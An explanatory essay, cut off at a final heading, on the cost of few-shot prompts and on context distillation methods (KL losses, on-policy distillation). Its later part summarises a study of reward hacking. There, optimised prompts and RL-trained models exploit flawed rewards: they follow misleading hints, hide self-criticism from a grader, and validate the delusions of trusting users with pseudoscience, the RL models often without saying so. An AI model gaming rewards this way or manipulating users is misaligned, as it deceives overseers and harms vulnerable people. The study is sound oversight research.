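# The cost and interference of few-shot prompts, and the case for distilling them into a model's weights

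## Few-shot prompts, weights and distillation

A few-shot prompt is a set of worked examples of a task that a developer places before a query to a language model. The model continues the pattern of the examples when it answers the query. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while it answers, so the developer has to send the examples again with every new query. Context distillation removes that need by training the model until it answers without the examples roughly as it did with them. This replaces a few pages of text that anyone could read and edit with small changes across billions of weights, which nobody can read in the same way.

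### Tokens, context windows and examples

Language models process text as tokens, each of which can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. This is approximate because a capital letter or a preceding space can change how a word is divided, and different models divide the same text differently. Companies that sell access to models count input tokens (what the customer sends) separately from output tokens (what the model generates), and may charge different prices for them.

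A model can take in only so many tokens at once, and the limit is its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, defines the window as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. It compares the window to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text used in training. GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020 that made few-shot prompting widely known, had a window of 2,048 tokens. Llama 2 had about 4,000 and Llama 3.1 about 128,000, as Li, Wang and Chen recount in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 has 1 million, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*

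The term "few-shot" got its present meaning from the paper that introduced GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave the model a number of demonstrations, each an input with its desired output, followed by one last input whose output the model had to supply. They allowed no change to the weights. The number of demonstrations usually lay between 10 and 100, because that was how many fitted into the window. With a single demonstration the setting is one-shot, and with only an instruction it is zero-shot. A very short few-shot prompt for labelling film reviews could look like this:

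```
Label each review as positive or negative.

Review: The plot drags and the ending makes no sense.
Label: negative

Review: Two hours flew by. I would happily see it again.
Label: positive

Review: Fine actors, wasted on a script with no jokes in it.
Label: negative

Review: I expected little and came out delighted.
Label:
```

The last review is the query. Given the three examples, a model will very probably continue with "positive" and add nothing more, because every earlier label was one word.

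Examples can improve accuracy as well as format. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Brown and colleagues measured GPT-3's accuracy at 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with many. On most of their tasks, the gap between zero-shot and few-shot results grew with model size.

The features of the examples that steer a model may not be the ones the prompt's author had in mind. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in the examples with random ones and found that performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell in all 12 models they tried. The set of possible labels, the kind of input text and the overall format mattered more. Those models are several generations old, and newer ones may well depend more on whether the labels are right. Anthropic's *Prompting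 best practices*, written for the company's models of 2026, still recommends examples as one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure, and advises developers to vary them enough that the model does not pick up unintended patterns.

### How a model reads a prompt

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer updates a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the text. An operation called attention passes information from one token to another. In every attention layer, the model uses each token's current vector to compute three more: a query, a key and a value. OpenAI's guide to prompt caching describes the query as what the token needs from the text around it, the key as an encoding of what the token represents, and the value as the information the token can contribute.

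To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query q with the key k of each token it can draw on, which gives one score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. Leaving out a scaling constant, the share of token i is

share(i) = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

and the layer then adds up the value vectors of all these tokens, each multiplied by its share. OpenAI illustrates this with the phrase "she sat by the river bank", where the token "river" pushes the vector for "bank" towards water and away from money. In the film-review prompt, the final "Label:" draws on the earlier reviews and labels by the same operation.

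In the models that generate text this way, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the keys and values of the examples cannot depend on the query that follows. *Range* (2026), a paper on storing and reloading these vectors, notes that two prompts with the same opening therefore produce identical keys and values for that opening. The examples can affect the answer only through their keys and values, because later tokens have no other access to them.

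Software that runs a model keeps these vectors in memory, in what engineers call the KV cache, so that it does not have to compute them again for each new output token. The cache is large. Li and colleagues give its size in bytes as

2 × L × H × D × S × b

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel copies of the attention operation, each with its own keys and values), D the length of each vector, S the number of tokens and b the number of bytes per stored number. The factor 2 is there because keys and values take up separate space. For a model built like the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, vectors of length 128 and 2 bytes per number, this comes to 327,680 bytes for every token. A prompt of 128,000 tokens fills about 40 gigabytes.

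A model answers a request in two phases, and a long prompt adds work to both. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. Prefill takes a lot of computation, the attention part grows with the square of the prompt's length, and the user sees no output until it finishes. In the second phase, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each step compares one new query with every key in the cache and appends one new key and value per layer. A decode step takes little arithmetic, but it has to read the whole cache from memory. For a prompt of S tokens and an answer of T tokens, Li and colleagues count TS + T(T − 1)/2 cached positions read in total. If a provider has kept the cache for a prompt's opening from an earlier request (prompt caching), it can skip most of prefill, but the decode steps still read the stored vectors.

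### Behaviour in text and behaviour in weights

Examples in a prompt affect only the request that contains them. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) starts from the observation that models perform better with instructions and examples in the prompt but lose the gain when these are removed. A change to the weights persists and affects every request the model answers, including those unrelated to film reviews, unless training has taught the model when to apply it.

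Prompts and weights also differ in how people can inspect and correct them. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, the Anthropic paper that introduced context distillation, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) say that one advantage of a prompt is that humans can easily interpret it. A developer who finds a wrong label in the examples can correct it, and the next request will use the corrected version. Correcting the weights requires more training, then tests to find out what the training did.

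The usual way to change a model's weights for a task is fine-tuning. The developer collects inputs with their desired outputs and runs the model on them. The loss is a number that measures how improbable the model made each desired output. The training program calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss, adjusts the weights accordingly, and repeats this over the whole collection. Brown and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning typically uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. They reported that it gives strong results on many benchmarks, but listed as drawbacks the need for a new dataset for every task, poor performance on inputs unlike the training data, and a tendency to rely on accidental features of that data.

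Fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt has a different effect from prompting it, as Askell and colleagues show with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its context window assigns very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on the list does not predict 64 straight away, though it picks up the pattern if the sequence continues. A prompted model computes P(X|C), the probability of text X given context C. Fine-tuning on C instead shifts P(X), the probability the model assigns to text in general, towards texts that resemble C. To reproduce a prompt's effect in the weights, the developer needs a different training target, which distillation provides.

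### Distillation and KL divergence

Classical distillation moves what a large model has learned into a smaller one that is cheaper to run. The large model is the teacher and the small one the student. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators, and trained the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities, which they call soft targets, in place of the correct answers alone. Soft targets contain more information than a bare label. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for a carrot, and the ratio tells the student something about which things resemble each other. Because such probabilities are often too small to affect training, the method first evens them out. It divides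 the model's raw scores z by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A higher temperature T brings the probabilities closer together. The teacher and student both use a high temperature during training, and the student goes back to T = 1 afterwards.

Hinton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74. The researchers then removed every image of a 3 from the smaller network's training data. It got many 3s wrong, mainly because its baseline score for that digit was far too low. After they raised the baseline, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, although it had never trained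 on one. The large network's probabilities for images of other digits had carried enough information about 3s to make up for the missing images. A student network can evidently learn behaviour that no example in its training data shows, and in other cases that behaviour could be unwanted.

Matching one set of probabilities to another requires a measure of how far apart they are, and the common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For every possible output x, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and then averages these logarithms using the probabilities of the first distribution:

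KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The result is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose a teacher gives a review a 90% probability of "positive" and 10% of "negative", while the student gives 60% and 40%. With natural logarithms, KL(teacher ‖ student) is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. KL(student ‖ teacher) is about 0.31, so the order matters. Putting the teacher first most heavily penalises a student that gives little probability to the teacher's likely outputs, while the reverse order most heavily penalises one that gives high probability to outputs the teacher rates as improbable. Hinton and colleagues minimised the cross-entropy, which differs from KL(teacher ‖ student) only by a term that does not depend on the student.

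In classical distillation, as Snell and colleagues put it, the teacher and student see the same input but start with different weights. Context distillation starts both models with the same weights and gives the teacher the prompt, while the student gets little or none of it. Training then reduces the divergence between their outputs.

### A 6,000-token prompt

A company that sorts film reviews by sentiment will serve as a running example. Its prompt holds 60 labelled reviews of about 100 tokens each, 6,000 tokens in all, and each new review is a query of another 100 tokens. The model takes in 6,100 tokens to produce a label of one or two tokens, and more than 98% of that input is the same every time. Over a million reviews, the input adds up to 6.1 billion tokens, of which 6 billion are copies of the prompt. On the 70-billion-parameter model described above, the examples occupy just under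 2 gigabytes of KV cache and the query about 33 megabytes.

Prompts of this length occur in practice. The one that Askell and colleagues distilled contained 14 fictional conversations totaling 4,600 words, or roughly 6,100 tokens by the three-quarters rule. That is about three times the size of GPT-3's window but only about 0.6% of a 1-million-token window, so a company using a current model seldom needs to remove such a prompt to make room.

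The company has three options. It can distil the prompt by training the model's weights until the model labels reviews correctly without the examples, and then send only the queries. It can keep the prompt and send the examples with every request. Or it can turn the examples into a detachable memory, a small trained add-on such as a KV cache or an adapter (a small set of extra weights), and load it only for film reviews. The last two options leave the model's own weights unchanged.

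## The case for distilling the prompt into the weights

Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation in December 2021 to avoid the disadvantages of a long prompt. Such a prompt takes up room in a finite context window, which also limits the prompt's length. The model also uses computation and memory on the same text every time it answers, unless the serving software is designed to avoid this. In their own models, the window held 8,192 tokens, and the 14 example conversations left about 1,500 for anything else. Windows have since grown more than a hundredfold, and prompt caching now reduces the repeated work, so the strength of the cost argument depends on current prices.

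Later papers repeat these reasons and add to them. Snell and colleagues point out that instructions and written-out reasoning can be more than ten times as long as the input they accompany. For the film-review company, the ratio is sixty to one. Snell and colleagues compare a prompted model to someone who has to recall a friend's phone number each time they type it, and distillation to the practice that makes typing it a habit. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, mention that prompts slow down answers and risk exposing sensitive instructions to users. Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, add that prompts need careful design and that models sometimes fail to use information in their context window.

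Most of these complaints arise because the model infers the task from the same 60 examples for each of a million reviews, when training could teach it the task once.

### Why fine-tuning on the prompt does something else

Askell and colleagues raised two objections to the obvious approach, fine-tuning the model on the text of the prompt. The practical one is that a single prompt is a tiny dataset, and training on it can easily damage the model's other abilities. The more basic one, which the counting example illustrates, is that fine-tuning shifts P(X), the model's overall distribution over text, while prompting gives P(X|C), its distribution given the prompt C.

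Fine-tuning on the list C = 1, 2, …, 63 lowers the loss

−log p(1) − log p(2 | 1) − log p(3 | 1, 2) − … − log p(63 | 1, …, 62)

Each term raises the probability of one number given the numbers before it, so none raises p(64), the probability that a text opens with 64. The fine-tuned model computes p(64) when its window is empty, whereas a model with the list in its window computes p(64 | 1, …, 63). With more training, Askell and colleagues' models became very confident at counting but still did not open with 64.

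The film-review prompt would have the same problem. Only about 100 of its 6,000 tokens are labels, so fine-tuning on the whole text would mostly train the model to write film reviews. The company could count only the labels in the loss, but that would be ordinary fine-tuning on only 60 examples. Snell and colleagues found that distillation worked better than this kind of direct training on the same examples. The gap is not always large, though. In Askell and colleagues' tests, much of distillation's advantage over fine-tuning on the prompt disappeared once they also gave both models a short prompt.

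### Copying the prompted model's predictions

Context distillation keeps the prompt as a condition. Askell and colleagues wrote its loss as

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where p₀ is the original model, which serves as the teacher with its weights fixed, C is the prompt, X a piece of text and p_θ the student. Training compares the two models' probabilities for the next token at every position in X. In the counting example, the teacher has read 1 to 63 and expects 64 before X has even begun. A student that matches it will open with 64 from an empty window, which fine-tuning on the list could not achieve.

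Askell and colleagues proposed drawing the text X from a large corpus instead of the prompt, which avoids the problem of the tiny dataset because the developer can use as much text as the training needs. According to an appendix to their paper, half of their text was the same kind of general data they had originally trained the models on, mostly web pages and books. The other half consisted of questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They put the assistant's label in front of the answers to keep this half close to the conversations in the prompt.

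They placed the prompt before each text, followed by a marker that opens a user's turn, and ran their largest model, with 52 billion weights, on the combined text. At every position they stored the log probabilities of the 50 most likely next tokens. The vocabulary had 65,536 tokens, so keeping them all would have meant storing about 1,300 times as many probabilities. Then they removed the prompt and trained models of every size to match the stored probabilities on the same texts. They grouped all tokens outside the top 50 into one extra category, so the KL divergence at each position compared 51 probabilities. The smaller models were therefore copying a larger model as well as a prompt, which combines context distillation with classical distillation.

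Nobody needs to label X or write answers for it, since the teacher only has to read it. But the choice of X determines what the student copies. On a web page about gardening, this loss trains the student to predict what the original model would predict after reading 14 conversations with an assistant. If the prompt distorts those predictions, the student learns the distortion too.

### A general procedure

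Snell and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for a chosen task. The developer supplies four things:

- An input distribution D, which is a source of raw inputs without labels. For the film company these are reviews. They can come from a collection, from a program that generates strings by rule, or from a language model. Snell and colleagues mostly had a model write the inputs after showing it a few examples.
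- A teacher template, which turns a raw input into the teacher's full prompt: the instruction, the 60 labelled reviews, and then the new review.
- A student template, which turns the same input into a much shorter prompt, perhaps "Sentiment:" and the review. It usually keeps a minimum of information about the task, so that the request still makes sense. In some of their experiments the student saw the raw input alone.
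- An answer extractor f, which cuts the final answer out of the teacher's output. If the examples show some reasoning before each label, the teacher will reason too, and f discards the reasoning. The student then has to learn to give the label directly.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw an input x from D.
2. Insert x into the teacher template and let the teacher generate an output y.
3. Apply f to y to get the answer.
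4. Insert x into the student template and adjust the student's weights so that the answer f(y) becomes more probable.

As a loss to minimise, this is

L(θ) = −E[ log P_θ( f(y) | T_student(x) ) ]

where E is the average over inputs x and over the teacher's outputs y. The teacher's weights do not change. No step refers to a correct label, so if the 60 examples lead the teacher to misread sarcasm, the student will train on the misreadings.

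Developers still use much the same plan. *Prompt Distillation*, Thinking Machines Lab's guide to its training service Tinker, applies it to labeling each text with one of 13 language codes, a task very similar to the film-review task. The model first acts as the teacher, generating labels with a long prompt, and then trains on those labels and the queries without the prompt.

Training on sampled answers loses the advantage of soft targets. If the teacher gives a review a 90% probability of "positive" and 10% of "negative", about one sample in ten will be "negative" and will train the student towards the less likely label. Snell and colleagues note that this makes the training signal noisy. They instead minimised the token-level KL divergence, which trains the student on both probabilities at once. Storing the teacher's full distribution over a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens takes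 a lot of memory, so they approximated it with 100 samples per token. In the example, about 90 of those would be "positive" and 10 "negative".

The procedure can also combine several prompts. In simultaneous distillation, the developer adds up the losses for K prompts and trains on the total:

L_total = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_K

This makes it possible to distil more examples than the context window can hold. Snell and colleagues tried it on translating English questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. They chose databases with descriptions so long that four worked examples fitted in the window but eight did not. Each teacher prompt contained a random four of the eight, so the student learned from all eight over the course of training. A film company with a million labelled reviews could do the same with random sets of 60.

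In sequential distillation, the student from one round becomes the starting point for the next, and a later prompt can overwrite an earlier one. If the company decides that lukewarm reviews now count as negative, for example, it edits the prompt, gives the new version to the teacher and trains the student again. The company therefore keeps the prompt as its working document even after distillation. Snell and colleagues also describe a recursive variant, in which each trained student serves as the next teacher, so the developer no longer needs two sets of weights.

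A student distilled on several tasks at once needs a cue for which task to perform. In one experiment, Snell and colleagues replaced the instruction in the student template with an index such as "[0]", and each index stood for a task. If each index had appeared only with its own task's inputs, the student could have ignored it and, for example, classified sentiment whenever it saw a film review. To prevent this, they paired every index with inputs from all the tasks, so that the student could identify the task only from the index.

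### Training the student on its own text

Both methods train the student on text it did not write. Askell and colleagues used text written by people, and Snell and colleagues used answers written by the teacher. In use, though, the student generates each token after tokens it generated earlier. If it makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from a context that did not appear in its training, and it may drift further with each token. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

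Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* uses chess to explain the problem. A beginner who watches a grandmaster sees excellent moves, but in positions that a beginner rarely reaches. A coach who grades every move of the beginner's own games would help more. In on-policy distillation, the teacher acts as this coach by grading each token the student writes.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, applied this to prompts. The student receives an input x without the prompt c and writes a complete answer y. The teacher then reads the prompt, the input and the student's answer. It generates no text of its own. At each position t, it supplies the probabilities that it would have given to the next token, considering the prompt and everything the student had written up to that point. The loss is the average divergence over the answer:

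L(θ) = E[ (1/|y|) Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_teacher(· | c, x, y₍<t₎) ) ]

Here π_θ is the student, |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before position t. The student writes new answers after each update, so the training text reflects the mistakes it currently makes. Ye and colleagues ran 50 updates with 128 inputs each and calculated the divergence over the student's 256 most probable tokens.

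They used system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, and lists of lessons that a model had drawn from its earlier attempts at problems, rather than few-shot prompts. The method doesn't require either kind of prompt, so c could also be 60 labelled reviews. The teacher may be a larger model or a copy of the student from before training. By default they kept the teacher's weights frozen, because training was less stable when the teacher changed along with the student.

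Token-by-token grading can locate the point where an answer went wrong. Thinking Machines Lab shows this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, using a large model as the teacher and no distilled prompt. The student treated the question as arithmetic and overlooked that the ice would melt. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning, but not the wrong answer at the end, because it was predictable from that reasoning.

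Ye and colleagues designed their method to fix two faults of the older one. One is exposure bias, which their method removes by training the student on text the student wrote. Exposure bias matters more when answers are long, because errors have more room to build up. It matters little for a film label of one or two tokens, but much more if the examples in the prompt show a page of reasoning before each verdict.

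The other fault is the order of the two models in the KL divergence. Askell and colleagues put the teacher first, which gives forward KL. Ye and colleagues argue that forward KL pushes the student to give some probability to everything the teacher might write, so a student that cannot match the teacher's probabilities exactly ends up with too broad a distribution and may hallucinate. Ye and colleagues put the student first, which gives reverse KL.

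### Forward and reverse KL on one review

Suppose the teacher, having read the 60 examples, gives a new review a probability of 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative". The student has no examples and gives 0.5 to each. With natural logarithms, which measure divergence in units called nats, the results are

forward KL = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

reverse KL = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511

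In the forward sum, the term above zero is the one for "positive", the label to which the student gives too little probability. In the reverse sum, it is the one for "negative", to which the student gives too much. With only two labels, giving too little probability to one means giving too much to the other, so either loss moves the student in the right direction. The difference between the two losses is easier to see when the student's errors are larger.

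| The student's error | Teacher's probabilities | Student's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot decide | positive 0.9, negative 0.1 | positive 0.5, negative 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.511 |
| Almost rules out the teacher's label | positive 0.9, negative 0.1 | positive 0.01, negative 0.99 | 3.821 | 2.225 |
| Often starts a sentence instead of giving a label | positive 0.9, negative 0.099, "The" 0.001 | positive 0.45, negative 0.05, "The" 0.5 | 0.685 | 2.761 |

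In the second row, the student gives almost no probability to the answer the teacher prefers, and forward KL is larger than reverse KL. The third row shows a common situation in context distillation. The examples have taught the teacher to give a bare label, but the student still begins a sentence with "The" half the time. Reverse KL is four times as large as forward KL because the student puts a lot of probability on a token that the teacher is very unlikely to produce.

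These tendencies are usually called mode-covering (forward KL) and mode-seeking (reverse KL), where a mode is a peak in the distribution. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes reverse KL as encouraging the student to concentrate on one likely mode of the teacher's distribution and ignore the others.

The value of a loss does not show how hard it pushes on each token. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning*, derive this push, the gradient with respect to the student's raw score for a token v. With π_S for the student's probabilities and π_T for the teacher's, it is

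forward KL: π_S(v) − π_T(v)

reverse KL: π_S(v) × [ log( π_S(v) / π_T(v) ) − KL(π_S ‖ π_T) ]

A negative value means training raises the score. In the second row of the table, forward KL gives "positive" a gradient of 0.01 − 0.9 = −0.89. Reverse KL gives −0.067, about 13 times weaker, because its gradient is scaled by the student's own probability of 0.01. In the third row, both lower the score of "The", but reverse KL does so more strongly, with a gradient of 1.73 compared with 0.50 for forward KL. Reverse KL is therefore good at stopping a student from doing what the prompt rules out, but weak at getting it to do something it would hardly ever do unprompted.

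That weakness matters for prompts because developers often write them to get behaviour the model would not otherwise show. Piskorz and colleagues instructed a teacher to reason in Spanish and then distilled it into a smaller student. With student-written text and reverse KL, the student largely kept answering in English. With the other combinations, it switched almost completely to Spanish. The researchers suspect that once the student has begun a sentence in English, even a teacher instructed to use Spanish predicts more English, so the student gets little correction. The Spanish was incidental to their experiment, and they count its absence as a possible advantage, but it would be a failure for a company that had distilled a prompt asking for Spanish answers.

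### Two separate choices

Ye and colleagues changed both which model writes the training text and which model comes first in the KL divergence. Piskorz and colleagues argue that these are separate choices, as do Zucchet and Linderman (2026) in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*. A developer with full access to both models' probabilities can use either form of KL on text from either source. Talaei and colleagues, for example, train on student-written text with forward KL.

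The direction of the KL divergence also matters less as the student improves. Zucchet and Linderman show that forward and reverse KL produce nearly the same updates once the student is close to the teacher. A lasting difference appears only if the student cannot match the teacher, and it appears in the entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities. At the end of training with forward KL, the student's entropy exceeds the teacher's on average by exactly the remaining divergence. With reverse KL, the student's entropy is usually lower than the teacher's. If the developer keeps updating the teacher from the student, these reductions can compound until the entropy collapses, which is a reason to freeze the teacher or update it slowly.

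This weakens Ye and colleagues' second criticism in the simplest cases. A student with the same architecture as its teacher can surely learn to give 0.9 and 0.1 for a film review, and if it does, forward KL will not leave it with too broad a distribution. The criticism is stronger when the prompt contains a lot of detailed information or the student is much smaller than its teacher.

Researchers also disagree about whether student-written text is worth the extra computation. The student has to generate new answers throughout training, whereas a developer can store the teacher's answers and reuse them. In Piskorz and colleagues' experiments, student-written text did not consistently improve accuracy on the task itself, though it helped on harder versions of one task. They found that forward KL was stable whoever wrote the text. Reverse KL worked much better when the student wrote it, so Ye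 and colleagues' choice to combine reverse KL with student-written text makes sense even if neither is necessary. These experiments used students of at most 1.5 billion weights and larger models as teachers, so they are only indirect evidence about a large model that distils its own prompt.

Talaei and colleagues point to a different weakness of student-written text. Without the prompt, the student tends to drift after a few tokens into generic text. The prompt barely changes the teacher's predictions for such text, so they nearly match the student's and provide little correction. In answers to chemistry questions, the average divergence between teacher and student in the first quarter of an answer was 3.3 times that in the last quarter. Beyond the 512th token, it was 17 times lower than at the fifth to eighth tokens. The developer uses compute to supervise the whole answer, even though most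 of the useful correction happens near the start.

Their remedy is to have the two models generate the text together. The student generates tokens by default, and at each token the training program compares its probabilities with those of the prompted teacher. If they differ by more than a set threshold, the teacher generates that token and the student continues from there. The teacher generates almost every token when the threshold is near zero, as in Snell and colleagues' procedure, and none when it is high enough. As the student learns to match the teacher, the teacher generates fewer tokens.

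All of these losses compare a teacher that has the prompt with a student that does not. They don't constrain how the student behaves when it is given the prompt again, which could easily happen if one team at the film company distils the examples while another keeps sending them. Wang and colleagues found that restoring the prompt often lowered accuracy. They add a term to the loss that penalises any difference between the student's predictions with and without the prompt, using those without it as the fixed reference. The comparison reuses answers that the student has already generated, so it requires one more pass through the model at each training step.

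## The case for keeping the examples in the prompt

Most of the case for keeping the examples in the prompt rests on the fact that a prompt is an ordinary text file. The film-review company can search the file, compare it with last month's version and see which labels changed. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares three ways of improving a language model system: training its weights, picking the best of several outputs, and rewriting its prompt. Wahi lists as an advantage of text that a developer can keep old versions, inspect each change and roll it back.

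A company can roll back weights too, if it has saved a copy of the old model. But undoing only part of a change is much harder than it is with a prompt. Suppose someone replaces ten of the 60 examples and accuracy on horror films drops. If the examples are in the prompt, the company can remove the new ones one at a time, rerun the same few hundred horror reviews each time, and find the one that caused the drop. A distilled model has no separate part for each example, so the company would have to edit the prompt, have the teacher relabel the reviews, and retrain the student for each example it wanted to test.

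Examples in a prompt are also easy to limit to one task. Code decides which requests include them, so if the company uses the same model to answer customers' emails, it can leave the examples out of those requests and they cannot affect the replies. One edit removes them everywhere, starting with the next request. When the company switches to a newer model, it can send the same 60 reviews and only has to test them again, whereas it would have to repeat a distillation from the start. *Prompt-MII* (Xiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds that fine-tuning requires access to the weights, which many customers of AI companies don't have, and that it often gives worse results than examples in the prompt.

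### Finding an exploit by reading the prompt

Readability matters most when a prompt contains something its owner did not intend. In a file of 60 reviews, that would usually be a wrong label. It could be something worse if a program wrote the prompt. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) studies that case.

They start from a problem with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts tasks, a reward function scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. Reward functions have flaws, and a model can learn to exploit them instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers often look for it in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. But a model doesn't need to write down a decision it can make without reasoning, and developers see reasoning only for the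 requests that come up.

Biddulph and Carroll let a program learn the same tasks by rewriting instructions. They used an existing prompt optimiser called GEPA, which works roughly as follows:

1. Start with some system prompt for the executor, the model that will do the task.
2. Run the executor on many training examples and score its answers with the reward function.
3. Show the examples, answers and scores to a second model, the optimiser, which proposes a better system prompt.
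4. Repeat, keeping the prompts that score best.

The executor's weights never change, so anything the procedure learns has to be in the prompt. If the optimiser finds an exploit that raises the score, it has to write prompt text that makes the executor use it, and that text would presumably be in plain English.

They tried this in three environments, each with a deliberate flaw in the reward:

- Hinted MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. Half of them come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward favours following the hint where there is one and answering correctly otherwise.
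- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas. Notes from past conversations show whether a user follows AI advice uncritically or checks it. The reward favours agreeing with the trusting users, delusions included.
- In Word Chain, the model builds a chain of words in which neighbours belong to a common phrase (rock, roll, dice) and then criticises its own work. A grading model reads the criticism, so a model that admits to a weak link may lose points for it.

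Biddulph and Carroll then compared the optimised prompts with RL-trained models across a range of hacking rates, checking whether each prompt described the exploit and whether the models mentioned it in their reasoning. A clear majority of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the exploit. In all three environments, RL-trained models that hacked about as often mentioned it less consistently.

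The contrast is clearest in Targeted Sycophancy. One optimised prompt first had the executor look through the user's history. The executor was then to "DEBUNK" the suspicion if the user consults doctors or lawyers and cross-checks facts, or "VALIDATE" it, with references to hidden knowledge or advanced technology, if the user acts on advice without review. Anyone who read this prompt could see what the executor would do. The RL-trained models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they did not believe the user's delusion, but they very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

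Biddulph and Carroll's choice of environments favoured the prompts, because they picked tasks where a model can use the exploit without reasoning about it first. They note that in programming tasks, where cheating takes planning, the chain of thought usually reveals it. Prompts may therefore have less of an advantage there.

Learned behaviour is also harder to inspect after RL than after context distillation, because no text describes it. A company that distils 60 examples can still read them, but reading them doesn't show whether the student learned the same thing from them as the teacher did.

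### Deleting the exploit

If an exploit is written in the prompt, someone can delete it. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model remove the parts of each optimised prompt that described reward hacking, which they call sanitization. The flawed reward generally fell, the true reward (a measure of what the researchers wanted) rose, and the executor hacked less often. Much of the benefit of the prompts' legitimate advice, such as how to structure an answer, survived. In a shortened version of the sycophancy prompt, sanitization removed the instructions for sorting users and the whole branch for believers, but kept the advice to cite psychology and neuroscience and to recommend things like therapy.

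In a few cases the model deleted the main description but left "remnants" that still caused some hacking, though less than before. In Hinted MMLU, the hint was sometimes a fake Python script that appeared to grade the answer. A system prompt that described the executor as a "logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, a style rule that recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the executor support the user's beliefs with pseudoscience. A prompt could also cause hacking by containing examples of it, even without an explanation.

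Biddulph and Carroll think a person could probably examine the prompt, notice the odd parts and work out whether they are exploits. That seems plausible, especially since an optimisation run produces only one prompt. But they had built the flaws themselves and knew what to look for. A developer who didn't know this might well mistake the line about jargon for a harmless matter of style.

A prompt also doesn't show bad behaviour the model already has. In an early version of Word Chain, the user's message asked for a "ruthlessly critical" assessment of each phrase, but the executor often wrote no criticism at all, even before optimisation. The optimiser didn't have to add the exploit, so the prompt might never have mentioned it. The researchers solved this by asking more forcefully for as many reasons as possible that each phrase might be invalid. Similarly, if the film company's model tends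 to take sarcasm for praise, the 60 examples may not show it, and the company would find out only by testing.

Keeping everything in text may also reduce performance. In two of the three environments, no optimised prompt matched the reward that RL reached, and the authors suspect that some strategies are hard to put into words. Since these environments rewarded exploits, part of the gap may be hacking that GEPA did not learn, which would be no loss. Other results are more favourable to prompts. *GEPA*, which introduced the optimiser, reports an average lead of 6 percentage points over GRPO, a common RL method, across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer attempts at the task. But when Liu, Xia and colleagues started GEPA from a defective prompt on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50% (*Reflection in the Dark*). They also object that a developer can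 read the final prompt but can't easily tell why the optimiser made each change.

Biddulph and Carroll narrowed the gap between GEPA and RL by showing GEPA sample answers from an RL-trained model. The answers helped even without that model's reasoning. This amounts to distillation in the opposite direction, from weights into text. A developer who already has a trained model can use it to find out some of what the model learned.

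### Prompts that nobody can read

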